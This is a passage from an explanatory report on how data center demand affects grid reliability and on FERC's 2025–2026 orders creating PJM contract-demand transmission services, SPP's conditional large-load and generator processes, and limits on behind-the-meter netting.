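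FERC reached a similar view in its winter assessment, finding that the country has more generation than last year but that data center demand leaves a smaller margin for error, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026). Larson (2026) reports in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* that NERC had found no high-risk region for summer 2026, which analysts called a reprieve rather than a fix.

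Robb (2026), NERC's chief executive, testified in March that 13 of the 23 areas in NERC's latest long-term assessment face resource adequacy problems over the next decade. Most of the new supply due in the next five years is batteries and solar. In PJM, solar panels that track the sun are rated at only 7%, and battery ratings are falling quickly.

NERC's demand figures could be too high, as PJM's have sometimes been. But according to POWER Magazine, NERC counts only data centers with a development commitment, so its forecasts are probably lower than the technology industry's.

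NERC also describes a form of curtailment that needs no prior agreement with the data center. As a last resort in an emergency, grid operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to order large loads onto their backup generators. This could prevent a blackout, but it would be a poor basis for planning because it depends on getting permission during a crisis and on generators that the grid operator may never have tested.

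### Limits on local lines

Both the Duke study and PJM's main simulation assume that power flows freely within a region. Under that assumption, a cut in demand in Ohio helps Virginia as much as the same cut in Virginia would.

For each of 27 zones, PJM separately calculates how much power the zone would need to import in an emergency and how much its transmission lines could bring in. If the lines could bring in less than 115% of what the zone would need, PJM sets a separate capacity requirement for that zone in its auction. For 2029/2030, PJM added its western region to the areas with separate requirements because of large forecast increases in summer and winter peak demand there.

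A data center in Dominion's zone certainly helps reliability when it cuts its own demand, but a contract with a plant in Illinois may not help, because the zone can import only a limited amount of power.

### Long cold spells

Cold weather is the hardest test for both options because it can last for days. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's assessment for the previous winter found enough supply for a normal peak but warned of long, widespread cold snaps, when demand can exceed forecasts by as much as 25%. *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026) reports that the power system ran "very close to the edge" during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. FERC and NERC did find better preparation and coordination in their review of that winter's Arctic cold.

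PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) explains that batteries discharge on the first day of such weather. If demand stays high overnight, no plant has power to spare for charging, so the batteries start the second day empty. An extra plant running from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m., when there is no shortage, would still help by letting the batteries recharge for the morning.

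This is why PJM projects that a four-hour battery's rating will fall from 57% to 30% in three years. The rating of demand response falls too, for two reasons that may not fully apply to data centers. First, PJM assumes that customers can cut less in winter than in summer. That makes sense for customers who mainly turn off air conditioning, but a data center that draws nearly the same power all year should be able to cut about as much in January as in July.

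Second, PJM assumes that nobody will call on demand response just to recharge batteries. A data center that cut its demand overnight would free the same power as an extra plant, so this part of the decline comes from PJM's assumptions rather than a physical limit. But the data center would have to accept cuts lasting many hours, on several nights in a row. If it relied on its own batteries to make those cuts, it would, like the grid, have to find enough power to recharge them.

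PJM's ratings for long events are uncertain. E3's *PJM ELCC / RRS Model Evaluation* (2025) suggested that PJM study a different way of sampling plant performance to capture events that last several days, which could lower the ratings of short-duration resources. It also suggested dispatching batteries and demand response more efficiently in the simulation, which could raise those ratings.

### Gas plants that fail together

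A data center's own gas plant may fail at the same time as other gas plants, because extreme cold can freeze equipment and limit the gas supply while homes need more gas for heating. Outages are also becoming more common. *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the energy lost to unavailable plants rose in 2025 by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal and 19.1 terawatt-hours for gas.

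Accreditation already partly accounts for this. PJM uses hourly records of plant outages since June 2012, so past cold spells in which many gas plants failed lower the rating of each one. Turbines with a second fuel are rated at 76%, compared with 59% for gas-only turbines, which shows roughly how much fuel stored on site helps.

But a rating is an average, and a plant can produce much less than its rating in a particular emergency. Suppose a severe cold spell leaves only half of the example data center's 1,375 MW plant running. The plant produces about 688 MW, and the data center takes the other 312 MW it needs from a grid that is short of power for the same reason. If the data center can also cut its demand by 300 MW, it takes only about 12 MW from the grid. Curtailment is therefore useful even to a data center whose plant meets its accredited requirement, as long as the cut doesn't depend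 on the same gas pipeline as the plant.

In PJM's outlook, the rating of gas-only turbines dips to 56% in 2030/2031 and then climbs to 71% by 2042/2043, because the riskiest simulated days become those with little wind, when gas plants have performed slightly better. This result depends on the vendor's forecast of new plants, though, and the rating of each turbine might fall if many data centers built them.

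### What happens when many loads are flexible

Each new flexible load lengthens the cuts for all flexible loads. A hypothetical region can serve 100 GW, and demand in the five highest hours of its worst day is 100, 97, 94, 91 and 88 GW. If 5 GW of flexible data centers connect, they have to cut 5 GW in the highest hour and 2 GW in the next. If 10 GW connect, they have to cut 10, 7, 4 and 1 GW in the four highest hours. Doubling the flexible load therefore lengthens the event from two hours to four and more than triples the energy cut, from 7 to 22 GWh.

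The Duke results follow this pattern. As the curtailment rate rises from 0.25% to 5%, the room for new load nearly triples, while the number of hours with cuts grows more than twentyfold. Areas where demand is already steady in their busiest season also have less room, and data centers make demand steadier. So the first few gigawatts of flexible load are much easier to accommodate than later ones. PJM would also be adding this load to a system that already counts on 8,711 MW of demand response for 2029/2030.

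The tight hours could also spread to other seasons. In PJM's outlook, the risk of fall shortages starts to grow after 2032, partly because plants are out of service for maintenance in the fall and partly because extreme demand in October is rising. A data center that agreed to cut its demand on winter mornings might also need to do so in the fall.

Whether curtailment is enough depends mostly on the size of the shortage. In October 2025, before it lowered its near-term demand forecast, PJM projected that its region would be short 26,734 MW of accredited capacity by 2035/2036 without further action. Occasional cuts could plausibly cover a gap of 3 GW, but a gap nine times as large would require deep cuts in many more hours, and customers might start to refuse them. Norris and colleagues therefore present flexibility as a complement to new supply. A grid operator could limit how much load connects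 on flexible terms, or let data centers connect early with curtailment and require new capacity later. The second approach uses curtailment when it is cheapest, while few loads depend on it, and gives developers time to build plants.

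## Transmission service for data centers that limit their withdrawals

In PJM, the transmission service agreement sets how much power a customer may draw from the grid, so a binding commitment to draw less naturally belongs there. Until recently, PJM had no service suited to such a commitment. It served all load in its region through Network Integration Transmission Service (network service), which gives a customer the right to draw its full demand at any time.

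Suppose a 400 MW data center is next to a 300 MW power plant. In most hours, the data center needs only 100 MW from the grid. Under network service, PJM plans for all 400 MW because the plant could fail, and the data center's utility or supplier pays for that full amount. If the data center would rather shut down 300 MW of its equipment whenever the plant stops, some of the lines built for it are unnecessary.

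FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) required PJM to offer alternatives for co-located loads. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC also issued the order because transmission owners had been handling co-located loads differently and developers could not tell which steps they had to take. FERC left most prices and terms to be decided after written arguments. Its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) settled many of them on 18 June 2026, the same day as the six show-cause orders, and gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to file the remaining details.

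### The three services and who can use them

The first new service is an interim form of network service that a customer can use while waiting for network upgrades. The other two are permanent and let the customer choose a contract demand, either firm or non-firm. A customer can combine firm and non-firm contract demand at one site, but it cannot combine either with network service.

All three include charges for ancillary services, which keep the grid stable. FERC bases the charges for two of these services, regulation and black start, on the data center's whole demand, including the part that its own plant serves, because the site relies on both even when it draws no power from the grid. Regulation corrects small moment-to-moment mismatches between supply and demand, and black start restores the grid after a blackout.

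| | Interim network service | Firm contract demand | Non-firm contract demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer requests | Network service for the whole load, plus interim service | A fixed number of MW | A maximum number of MW, which can be zero, reserved as needed |
| Study | At PJM's discretion | Same group study as new network service | Procedure that PJM must write, based on spare line capacity |
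| Order of curtailment | Before paid demand response and firm service | Together with network service | Before paid demand response and firm service |
| Transmission price | Full network rate | Network rate on the contract demand | Lower maximum rate, or discounts, on the reserved amount |
| Capacity PJM buys | None | Enough for the contract demand | None |
| Regulation and black start | Charged on whole load | Charged on whole load | Charged on whole load |
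| Control equipment | Required | Required | Required |

A data center qualifies if it is willing and able to limit its withdrawals and has a meter separate from the generator's. In June FERC extended the services to loads with "behind-the-meter" generation, meaning a generator that supplies a customer without using the transmission system. A data center with no generator still doesn't qualify, even if it can limit its withdrawals.

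The utility companies Exelon and FirstEnergy called this an undue preference, since other customers could install the same protective equipment. Industrial customers wanted FERC to open the services to anyone who could cut demand. FERC dismissed both arguments as premature and outside the scope of the co-location case. The industrial customers may still win broader access through the show-cause order to PJM.

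A data center may also need its utility's cooperation. FERC requires PJM to offer the services but does not require any utility to take them on a data center's behalf. Where state law does not let large customers buy transmission service themselves, a reluctant utility could leave a data center with only ordinary network service.

### Interim service until the upgrades are finished

The interim service is for a data center that wants full network service but would otherwise wait years for new lines. The customer files a separate application and pays an extra study fee. PJM then consults the transmission owner and decides how many megawatts it can supply reliably until the lines are built, which may be none.

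Vistra and Constellation, which own power plants, objected that PJM had not described the studies or their deadlines, and that this left room for delay and discrimination. FERC allowed PJM this discretion because the service is temporary. FERC compared the service to the provisional service that a new generator can receive before its upgrades are complete, for which PJM has similar discretion.

PJM can curtail interim customers when the lines cannot carry their load or when the region runs short of generation or reserves. They pay no capacity charge because PJM buys no capacity for them. They pay the full network rate for transmission, even though PJM curtails them before firm customers who pay the same rate.

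Once the upgrades are finished, the customer automatically converts to ordinary network service. In December FERC refused to let the interim period continue until the region also had enough generation for the new load. A data center can therefore become a firm customer while the region is still short of power plants, and the interim service then stops helping with that shortage.

### Firm service up to a contract demand

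In the example, the customer might request 100 MW of firm contract demand, and the data center could never draw more than that from the grid. PJM would plan its lines and buy capacity for 100 MW, and in an emergency it would treat that 100 MW exactly like network service.

This choice probably won't get a data center through the studies any sooner. FERC told PJM to study these requests in the same groups as requests for new network service, so that neither kind gets ahead of the other. A smaller request may still need fewer upgrades, which could save time later.

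Capacity for 300 MW of load costs about $33 million a year at the price and requirement in PJM's July auction. The customer no longer pays this or the transmission charge on those 300 MW. The net gain is smaller than these savings because output that the plant sets aside for the data center would normally earn nothing in the capacity market.

The minimum term is one year, but a customer that wants to leave must give notice 42 months before the start of a delivery year, because PJM buys capacity in advance. The customer also cannot move any of its firm demand to the non-firm service for five years. FERC wanted to stop customers from switching whenever they expected capacity prices to rise, and it rejected PJM's proposed exception for sites where the plant or the load changes materially.

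The service is also poorly suited to the way data centers grow. Operators often fill a campus over several years, and each increase in contract demand requires a new request. The alternative is to reserve the final amount at the start and pay for it before using it. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, complained that this left no workable path for phased projects. FERC replied that such customers should consider network service, which allows for growth.

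### Non-firm service up to a contract demand

With the non-firm service, the customer agrees on a maximum withdrawal with PJM and reserves some or all of that amount when it expects to need power. PJM grants a reservation only if the lines have spare capacity. A data center that never intends to draw power from the grid takes the service at 0 MW, which keeps it connected but gives it no right to do so.

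PJM proposed a much narrower version. The data center in the example would have had to take 100 MW of firm service and 300 MW of non-firm service, and could have used the non-firm service only while its plant was out. If PJM's studies showed that the grid could not provide the non-firm part, the customer would have had to buy firm service instead. FERC rejected these conditions because they would have forced a flexible customer to pay for upgrades it did not want. A customer may now request any amount, on any day, whether or not its plant is running.

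PJM objected on reliability grounds. It does not plan its lines for non-firm load, so serving that load means running equipment closer to its limits, with less margin for unexpected events. PJM expected that its operators would have to adjust their plans almost every time they provided the service. FERC found that PJM had shown no evidence for this and pointed out that PJM can refuse a reservation when capacity is tight. PJM can also hold back a larger safety margin when it calculates spare capacity, or ask FERC to let it curtail these customers earlier.

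The market monitor called the service untenable. It argued that power plants break down often enough that data centers would regularly rely on the grid. If many did so, it said, the system would become unmanageable and the service too unreliable to be worth having. FERC dismissed this as a late challenge to its December order and added that non-firm customers should expect frequent cuts.

That answer addresses the customer's risk better than the operator's. A few non-firm data centers can use idle lines with little harm to anyone, but PJM has no experience curtailing thousands of megawatts of such load at short notice. FERC partly acknowledged this by requiring an annual public report. It suggested that the report include how often, and by how much, PJM curtails these customers and refuses their reservations in each zone.

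Until those reports exist, a developer has little basis for estimating how many hours a year it would be curtailed. Two clean-energy trade groups asked FERC to make PJM publish modeled estimates, and warned that customers would otherwise default to network service. FERC required PJM to put the order of curtailment in its tariff but allowed it to put the detailed triggers in its manuals and individual agreements, so that operators keep flexibility in an emergency.

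The parties also disagreed about the price. The transmission owners wanted the same maximum rate for firm and non-firm service, with discounts to be considered later. FERC refused because PJM cuts non-firm customers first, which makes their service inferior. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative called a lower rate a subsidy. FERC replied that non-firm customers' payments reduce what firm customers owe for lines that would otherwise be partly idle. That argument is convincing as long as the capacity really is spare.

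### A 400 MW data center in three emergencies

The table below applies the rules to the 400 MW data center and its 300 MW plant, assuming that PJM has granted each request in full, cuts non-firm service to zero when it has to, and does not have to cut service to firm customers.

| Service | Plant trips, grid normal | Local line overloaded, plant running | Region short, plant running |
|---|---|---|---|
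| Interim, 400 MW | 400 MW from grid | Nothing from grid; 300 MW from plant unless it is a capacity resource | Same as for an overloaded line |
| Firm, 100 MW | 100 MW from grid | 100 MW from grid, 300 MW from plant | 100 MW from grid, 300 MW from plant |
| Non-firm, 100 MW | 100 MW from grid, if reserved | 300 MW from plant | 300 MW from plant |
| Firm, 100 MW, plus non-firm, 300 MW | 100 MW from grid, plus up to 300 MW if reserved | 100 MW from grid, 300 MW from plant | 100 MW from grid, 300 MW from plant |

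If the data center has only 100 MW of firm service, a plant failure is the hardest event to handle. The data center has to shed 300 MW at once, or its draw will jump far above the limit. Industrial customers told FERC that many traditional large loads cannot shut down that quickly.

A further 300 MW of non-firm service could cover the gap, but PJM has to approve a reservation beforehand, and plants fail without warning. A customer without a reservation must cut its load while it waits for PJM's answer. It could keep a reservation in place at all times, but it would have to pay for it throughout. Industrial customers wanted cheap backup on demand. FERC replied that PJM has to plan for such a customer at every hour, however rarely it needs the power, so network service at full price is appropriate.

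The plant may also trip on a freezing morning when the region is already short of power. The non-firm 300 MW is then unavailable, and the data center can draw only its firm 100 MW. Under network service, it would add 300 MW to demand during the shortage. Contract demand therefore protects the region even when the data center's own plant fails, provided the data center actually sheds the load.

Under the interim service, a curtailed data center may not use the plant next door if that plant is a capacity resource, meaning that PJM pays it to be available to the whole region. The data center would have to shut down or use other backup while the plant supplied everyone else. PJM argued that it needs all such plants in an emergency and has first call on their output.

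Enchanted Rock, a company that supplies on-site generation, considered this unfair to a data center that had paid for the plant. It also argued that a plant still waiting for its connection agreement cannot yet be a capacity resource. FERC agreed with PJM about plants that are already capacity resources and with Enchanted Rock about plants that aren't. A data center may use a neighboring plant that has no connection service yet, or only provisional service, even if the plant's owner is seeking capacity status. For a data center that plans to run on its own generation during interim cuts, the date the plant takes on its capacity obligation could matter as much as the plant's size.

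### Control equipment and penalties

PJM wanted to require non-firm customers, but not those with firm contract demand, to have equipment that limits their withdrawals. FERC required it for all three services, because otherwise only the threat of a penalty would keep a firm customer within its limit. The customer can propose its own design and pays for the studies. PJM and the transmission owner decide whether the design is good enough. A special protection scheme, which acts automatically when set conditions occur, needs a complete second system in case the first fails. FERC found no good reason for PJM's demand that the firm and non-firm parts of a load use separate cables.

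A customer that draws more power than it has reserved pays a penalty based on twice the firm rate. PJM checks withdrawals in every five-minute interval. If the firm rate were $87,600 per MW-year, or $10 per MW for each hour, a customer that exceeded its reservation by 100 MW in three intervals within an hour would pay 100 MW × $20 per MW × 3 intervals, or $6,000. Larger daily, weekly, monthly and annual charges apply if the customer exceeds its reservation again.

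A sum like $6,000 would hardly matter to a 400 MW data center. PJM argued more generally that many customers would rather pay than shut down, and it proposed to bar a customer from the service after a single failure to curtail. FERC agreed that payments alone were not enough but considered the proposed ban too strict. PJM will instead end the agreement for the site after the second failure, and the customer's agreements for other sites will continue.

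Faulty equipment has similar consequences. After one malfunction, PJM can suspend service for up to 120 days while it investigates. After a second, PJM ends the agreement. In the example, a suspension would leave the data center with only its 300 MW plant for up to four months. Developers protested that a malfunction does no harm if the site draws no extra power. FERC disagreed, because PJM runs the grid on the assumption that the equipment works.

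A customer that loses its agreement can still apply for network service, but that service starts only after all necessary upgrades are complete. A data center could therefore lose its right to grid power for years. That risk is a much stronger deterrent than the fines, and lenders will probably study it closely. The agreement is with the utility or supplier, so it bears the penalties first. Two electric cooperatives worried about being liable for a data center's mistakes, and FERC answered that they do not have to take the service.

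### Paying for a grid the data center barely uses

A data center that takes 0 MW pays nothing for transmission lines. It pays for regulation and black start, but Vistra put these at 0.5% of PJM's total monthly billings. The transmission owners argued that such a site still benefits from the grid because it steadies the frequency and voltage of the site's supply. They proposed a "grid reliance charge" on the difference between a site's total demand and its reserved service, initially set at 25.8% of the transmission owners' costs. For the data center with 100 MW of firm service, the charge would have been roughly equivalent to paying for another 77 MW.

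Constellation thought the charge was far too high because it included equipment sized for a peak that these customers do not add to. It suggested charging them for the smallest grid that could connect them. FERC adopted neither method. It found that nobody had described the benefits or their cost in enough detail, and it left the question open until customers have used the services for a while.

Commissioner Judy Chang agreed, with some unease. She had warned in December that other customers might have to pay more if many data centers took little or no transmission service, and in June she said she was ready to act if that happened. Her concern is well founded because much of the cost of existing lines is fixed, so other customers pay most of any charge that one customer avoids. But they also save money when a data center doesn't require a new line, and which effect is larger will depend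 on how many megawatts these data centers reserve.

Environmental groups raised the opposite problem with data centers that take full network service. In their example, a 1,000 MW data center would contribute only $203 million toward a set of transmission projects costing $5.08 billion. FERC declined to address the issue in the co-location case.

### When the services can start

PJM asked to start all three services on 1 June 2029 but offered to accept applications earlier. It said that the 2029/2030 auction was the first in which it could account for them, and that its software does not distinguish between kinds of load.

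Developers replied that PJM buys no capacity for the interim and non-firm services, so the auction calendar should not delay them. Constellation also noted that PJM had planned to start its own curtailment program, connect-and-manage, in July 2027. FERC found PJM's reasons too vague, told it to reconsider, and asked whether the interim and non-firm services could start sooner, but did not set a date. A start in 2029 would greatly reduce the value of the interim service, which is meant to save data centers from waiting.

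### The Southwest Power Pool's conditional service

SPP's seven-year temporary service is called Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, or CHILLS. It builds on a category for loads of 50 MW or more that FERC approved in January 2026. Wright & Talisman's *The HILLs Have Ayes* (2026) explains that loads in this category face enhanced studies and continuing operating requirements. According to SPP, studying a load paired with new or planned generation takes 90 days.

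SPP normally requires a transmission customer to have enough generation for its load. Utility Dive reported that this generation often needs network upgrades that can take years, so CHILLS lets a data center start on whatever transmission capacity is available. SPP can curtail the data center during grid emergencies or "other unforeseen conditions", according to Energy Central. That wording is broad, so a data center in SPP will also find it hard to predict how many hours it will be curtailed.

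CHILLS most resembles PJM's interim service, since both are meant to lead to firm service. The main difference is that PJM's interim period ends when the lines are ready, while SPP's conditional period can also cover the time needed to secure generation. The data center therefore remains curtailable until it has a supply, which makes SPP's design the better protection for a region short of power plants. SPP's seven-year limit also gives the supplier a deadline, although a data center whose plant or lines are late could be left without service through no fault of its own.

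Participants in the PJM case argued over whether PJM should copy SPP. Developers preferred SPP's approach to curtailment, in which the grid operator uses scheduling to reduce non-firm service in advance and relies less on automatic equipment that acts after a line fails. They also cited CHILLS as evidence that a grid operator can introduce a curtailable service quickly.

Constellation wanted PJM to adopt SPP's penalties, which are purely financial and apply when a customer exceeds its reservation. The transmission owners objected that SPP has a different network and expects fewer large loads, and that data centers in PJM may operate their own control equipment. FERC kept the tougher penalties for PJM, saying that it allows regions to differ. It did not explain why financial penalties would be enough in SPP when it had just agreed with PJM that they are not enough to make a data center switch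 off.

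## Connecting power plants built to serve a data center

A data center that agrees to limit its withdrawals from the grid usually needs its own power plant, and that plant normally connects to the grid too. In PJM, a plant that serves only a neighboring data center goes through much the same studies as one that sells power across the region. In its June 2026 show-cause order, FERC asks PJM for quicker ways to connect plants whose developers agree to limit their output. SPP already has a quicker process for such plants.

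### Why a new plant can wait years

PJM studies new plants in groups. Each group goes through an application stage, three rounds of studies and a final negotiation, and after each round developers decide whether to continue. The studies look for lines and other equipment that the new plants would overload. As FERC explains, developers pay the full cost of the smallest set of network upgrades that the grid needs only because of their projects. Projects that contribute to the same overload share the cost.

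When one developer drops out, another's share can rise, and PJM may have to repeat part of the study. The Clean Energy Buyers Association told FERC that developers file several requests to find out prices and dates, then cause delays by withdrawing late. The volume of requests is also a problem. SPP, a much smaller region than PJM, had 161.1 GW of proposed plants under study in July 2025, nearly as much as PJM's record demand.

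PJM has tried to speed up urgent projects before. In early 2025 it invited developers to join a group it was about to study. It found 89 projects eligible and chose 51, totaling 11.8 GW of rated capacity, according to FERC. Applications closed on 14 March 2025, and PJM plans to complete the group's connection agreements on 26 February 2027, almost two years later.

### Why a nearby data center can reduce the upgrades

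Suppose a 300 MW plant is two substations away from a 300 MW data center. If the plant produces 300 MW whenever the data center uses 300 MW, the power flows from the plant to the data center, and the wider grid carries about what it carried before. FERC reasons that PJM would then need to study only the local effects, as if the plant and the data center shared a substation. If PJM left the data center out of the study, it would model 300 MW spreading across the region and might find that upgrades are needed far away. Eolian blamed this kind of omission for the cancellation of its project.

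The benefit lasts only while the plant's output matches the data center's demand. If the data center stops, the plant sends 300 MW onto lines that haven't been upgraded to carry it. If the plant stops, the data center draws 300 MW from the grid. The plant's connection agreement covers only the first problem, because it doesn't give anyone the right to take power from the grid. The data center's utility or supplier still has to arrange transmission service.

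### The three options in the June order

FERC gave PJM three examples of what it might offer. PJM may combine them or propose something else.

| Option | Control commitment | What PJM would study | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast matching: a plant serves a large load nearby | Output matches the load's hourly forecast | Local effects | Interim for a load elsewhere on the network; possibly permanent for a co-located load |
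| Shared connection: a new plant and load join an existing plant | Net injection stays within the existing agreement | Whether the additions fit the earlier studies | Interim or permanent |
| Zero injection: a new plant and load share a new connection | Controls prevent any injection | Not specified, but with no exports to carry | Interim or permanent |

With forecast matching, the plant and the data center can have different connections and owners. Power crosses the public network between them, so FERC considers the service an interim step toward one of PJM's standard connection services. The developer would still have to pass the ordinary studies, but the plant could run in the meantime.

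A shared connection uses capacity that PJM has already studied. Constellation, which owns many existing plants, told FERC that projects sharing a connection could come online faster because they benefit from upgrades already in place. The order does not list the studies these projects would still need. The best guide is probably PJM's current "surplus" service, which lets a new plant use the spare part of an existing connection. For that service, PJM checks short-circuit currents, stability and the plant's effect on voltage, and it studies line flows only where necessary.

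Zero injection is the simplest option for the wider grid, because a plant that never exports power cannot overload distant lines. The plant would probably still need short-circuit and stability checks, since it runs while connected to the grid. FERC was open to making zero-injection service permanent.

Power plants located beside their data centers already have some shortcuts for connecting to the grid. In December 2025, FERC required PJM to clarify that developers may request less connection capacity than a plant's full output. They may also request provisional service before the final studies are complete. These rules don't help a plant at a different location from its data center, even one only two substations away.

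### A 600 MW plant that adds a plant and a data center

A hypothetical 600 MW plant has an agreement to inject up to 600 MW. Its owner adds a 300 MW plant and a 300 MW data center behind the same connection. The net injection is the output of both plants minus the data center's demand.

| Event | Existing plant | New plant | Data center | Net injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything runs | 600 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW | 600 MW |
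| Data center trips | 600 MW | 300 MW | 0 MW | 900 MW |
| Controls then shut the new plant | 600 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW | 600 MW |
| New plant trips | 600 MW | 0 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Existing plant trips | 0 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW | 0 MW |
| Both plants trip | 0 MW | 0 MW | 300 MW | −300 MW |

In normal operation, the grid receives the same amount of power as before. The controls must be designed for when the data center trips and net injection jumps to 900 MW, 300 MW more than the agreement allows and more than PJM studied. Turning a large plant down gradually could leave the connection above its limit for minutes, so the safest response is to disconnect the new plant automatically. When the data center restarts, it must wait for that plant or take power from the existing one, which would reduce the supply to the grid.

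The controls must also limit the plants' output when the data center uses less power. If it uses only 180 MW, the two plants together may produce no more than 780 MW.

If the new plant fails, the connection stays within its limit, but the grid receives 300 MW less than usual. That could matter on a cold morning when PJM is counting on the existing plant. Cutting the data center's demand by 300 MW would restore delivery to the full 600 MW. If both plants fail, the site needs 300 MW from the grid, and whether the data center may take that power or must shut down depends on the site's transmission service.

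Without the new plant, the data center would permanently take 300 MW that the grid used to receive. Other areas may have relied on that power, so losing it can require network upgrades. FERC confirmed that the existing plant's owner pays for those upgrades. Exelon and FirstEnergy wanted to spread such costs across all network customers, including the new data centers. FERC replied that PJM's tariff already charged plant owners for upgrades made necessary by their changes. The rule gives an owner a good reason to add a new plant instead of diverting an existing one.

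### SPP's studies for large loads

FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026) approved two SPP processes that took effect on 15 January 2026, one for studying large loads and one for studying plants built to serve them.

The load process covers new sites, and expansions of existing ones, of at least 50 MW connected above 69 kilovolts. It also covers loads of 10 MW or more at lower voltages, because a smaller load can strain a weaker line. SPP adds up to three studies to its ordinary ones:

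- SPP's main study tests power flows and short-circuit currents. The customer pays a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit, and SPP aims to report within 90 days.
- If the main study finds weaknesses, SPP runs a more detailed simulation of very fast electrical disturbances, for a further deposit of $200,000.
- The local transmission owner may require its own study, for a deposit of $25,000.

Customers pay the actual cost of the studies and get back any unused deposit. SPP can give a new date if it needs longer than the 90 days. The operating requirements for approved loads include remote disconnection.

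SPP hoped that faster studies would keep serious customers and that the fees would deter speculative ones. Both problems already existed. Requests from loads above 100 MW fell from nearly 11 GW in 2022 to about 6 GW in 2024, and SPP told FERC that its slow studies could be one reason. As a baseline for judging the new process, SPP slides show that customers requested about 18,100 MW for large loads in 2021 and 2022 and signed service agreements for about 7,400 MW, or 41%.

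### SPP's companion process for plants

The companion process, the High Impact Large Load Generation Assessment (HILLGA), is optional for developers. They may apply at any time, and SPP studies each plant individually instead of waiting to form a group.

The plant must connect no more than two substations from the load, or one if it connects to a 765-kilovolt line. It may serve several large loads if the plant and loads together involve no more than five substations. In each hour, SPP limits the plant's normal output to the load's forecast demand, but it can order more in an emergency.

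SPP also limits the plant's accredited capacity to 125% of the load, or to 110% plus the region's reserve margin if that is higher. With a reserve margin of 20%, for example, a 300 MW data center could have 390 MW of accredited capacity. Enchanted Rock asked FERC to raise the 125% to 150%, because data centers that want power at least 99.9% of the time need spare generators. SPP replied that owners may build as many spares as they like, since the limit applies only to what they may inject. Enchanted Rock then dropped its request.

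The entry requirements are stricter than those in SPP's ordinary process. A developer needs control of the site and evidence of progress, such as a signed contract or a land-use application. The developer of a 300 MW plant pays a $20,000 fee, a $250,000 study deposit and $2.4 million in security. The plant must start operating within five years of the study agreement.

SPP's advertised 90 days for a HILLGA plant cover only the main study. Checking and correcting the application, then negotiating and signing the agreement, bring the total to about six months if each step takes its full time. That is still much faster than PJM's group studies and quick enough for a data center that takes two years to build.

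SPP designed the process to protect developers already waiting in the ordinary queue. HILLGA plants do not move ahead of them, and outside consultants do most of the work. Because the plants serve only a local load, SPP expects them to have little effect on other projects' upgrade costs.

The service ends five years after the plant starts operating. To stay connected, the owner must complete SPP's ordinary process before then. Gas plants usually run for decades, so lenders will want to know whether the plant can stay connected after the fifth year, and a cautious developer would enter the ordinary queue at once. The connection also doesn't include the right to deliver power to the data center, so the plant may at first have to rely on short-term or non-firm transmission service.

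Another weakness is that the output limit is based on the data center's forecast demand rather than its actual demand. If the data center trips mid-hour, the limit alone does not stop the plant from sending 300 MW to the wider grid. SPP's market monitor told FERC that large loads had no incentive to submit accurate forecasts, and called for further tariff changes. An inflated forecast would also raise the plant's limit. Automatic controls of the kind needed for a shared connection would be a stronger safeguard.

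FERC Commissioner David Rosner praised the plan in a concurrence for encouraging "bring-your-own-new-generation" solutions. The Solar Energy Industries Association also supported it but wanted SPP to report regularly on whether it worked. SPP answered that it already monitors all its services. A public report would be more useful than monitoring alone to other regions, where several developers and utilities want to copy the process.

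### PJM's expedited track for large plants

PJM's new fast track, which took effect on 31 July 2026, is for plants that serve the whole region. A plant does not need to be near a data center, and its developer does not have to match anyone's demand. PJM accepts up to ten requests per calendar year until the end of 2027 and expects to spend about 60 days reviewing each one.

Each project must provide at least 250 MW of accredited capacity, a compromise between proposals for 100 and 500 MW. At PJM's ratings for the next auction, a project would need about 333 MW of combined-cycle gas generation, 424 MW of gas-only turbines or 439 MW of four-hour batteries. The 300 MW plant in the earlier example would not qualify, because even as a combined-cycle plant it would be accredited for only 225 MW. A developer could qualify by building a larger plant for several data centers.

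The relevant state authority must also commit to supporting a request for faster siting. This requirement addresses siting delays, which PJM cannot fix itself, but it gives states considerable influence over which plants can use the track. Expansions of existing plants qualify if the plant already has a connection agreement.

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro told FERC that ten projects a year were too few. If developers filled all 20 places with plants of the minimum size, they would add 5,000 MW of accredited capacity, less than the July auction's shortfall of 6,831 MW. Larger plants could close that gap, but probably not before the 2028/2029 delivery year. Vistra objected that PJM had not explained how the track would help plants enter the next few auctions. FERC approved the plan without weighing alternatives, as section 205 allows.

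### Why FERC limited netting

Large users could also use their own plants through what the industry calls netting. Under a rule FERC approved in 2004, a PJM customer could subtract the output of an on-site generator from its demand, and the rule set no limit on how much it could subtract. The customer then paid for transmission only on the remaining demand, and PJM planned lines and bought capacity for only that amount.

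In December 2025 FERC found the rule unreasonable. PJM had designed it for much smaller sites, such as a warehouse with solar panels. A data center with hundreds of megawatts of netted generation still had the right to full service from the grid whenever its plant failed. FERC concluded that PJM would have to serve demand it had bought no capacity for, and that other customers could have to pay for the reserves.

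Industrial customers argued that FERC had long based transmission charges on actual use, and that a factory that invests in a generator should pay less, just as one that cuts its demand does. FERC replied that customers with network service pay for the right to draw their full demand at any time, whether or not they use it. That answer is persuasive for data centers, because a site that draws nothing from the grid at the yearly peak may need hundreds of megawatts an hour later.

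The argument is less persuasive for a factory whose machines stop when its generator stops. FERC recognized this and told PJM to exempt certain plants that produce both heat and power, if the site's demand falls with the generator's output.

### How the 50 MW threshold works

PJM proposed to allow netting only at sites with no more than 50 MW of generation. FERC accepted the 50 MW limit but applied it to the demand a customer subtracts, not to the size of the generator. It also rejected PJM's all-or-nothing approach, under which a customer serving more than 50 MW from its own plant could have subtracted none of it. Every customer may now subtract up to 50 MW at each electrical location. Backup generators that run only when the grid is in trouble do not count toward the limit.

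For the 400 MW data center with a 300 MW plant, the change is large:

| Arrangement | Demand the utility pays for | Most the site may draw |
|---|---|---|
| Network service, old netting rule | 100 MW | 400 MW |
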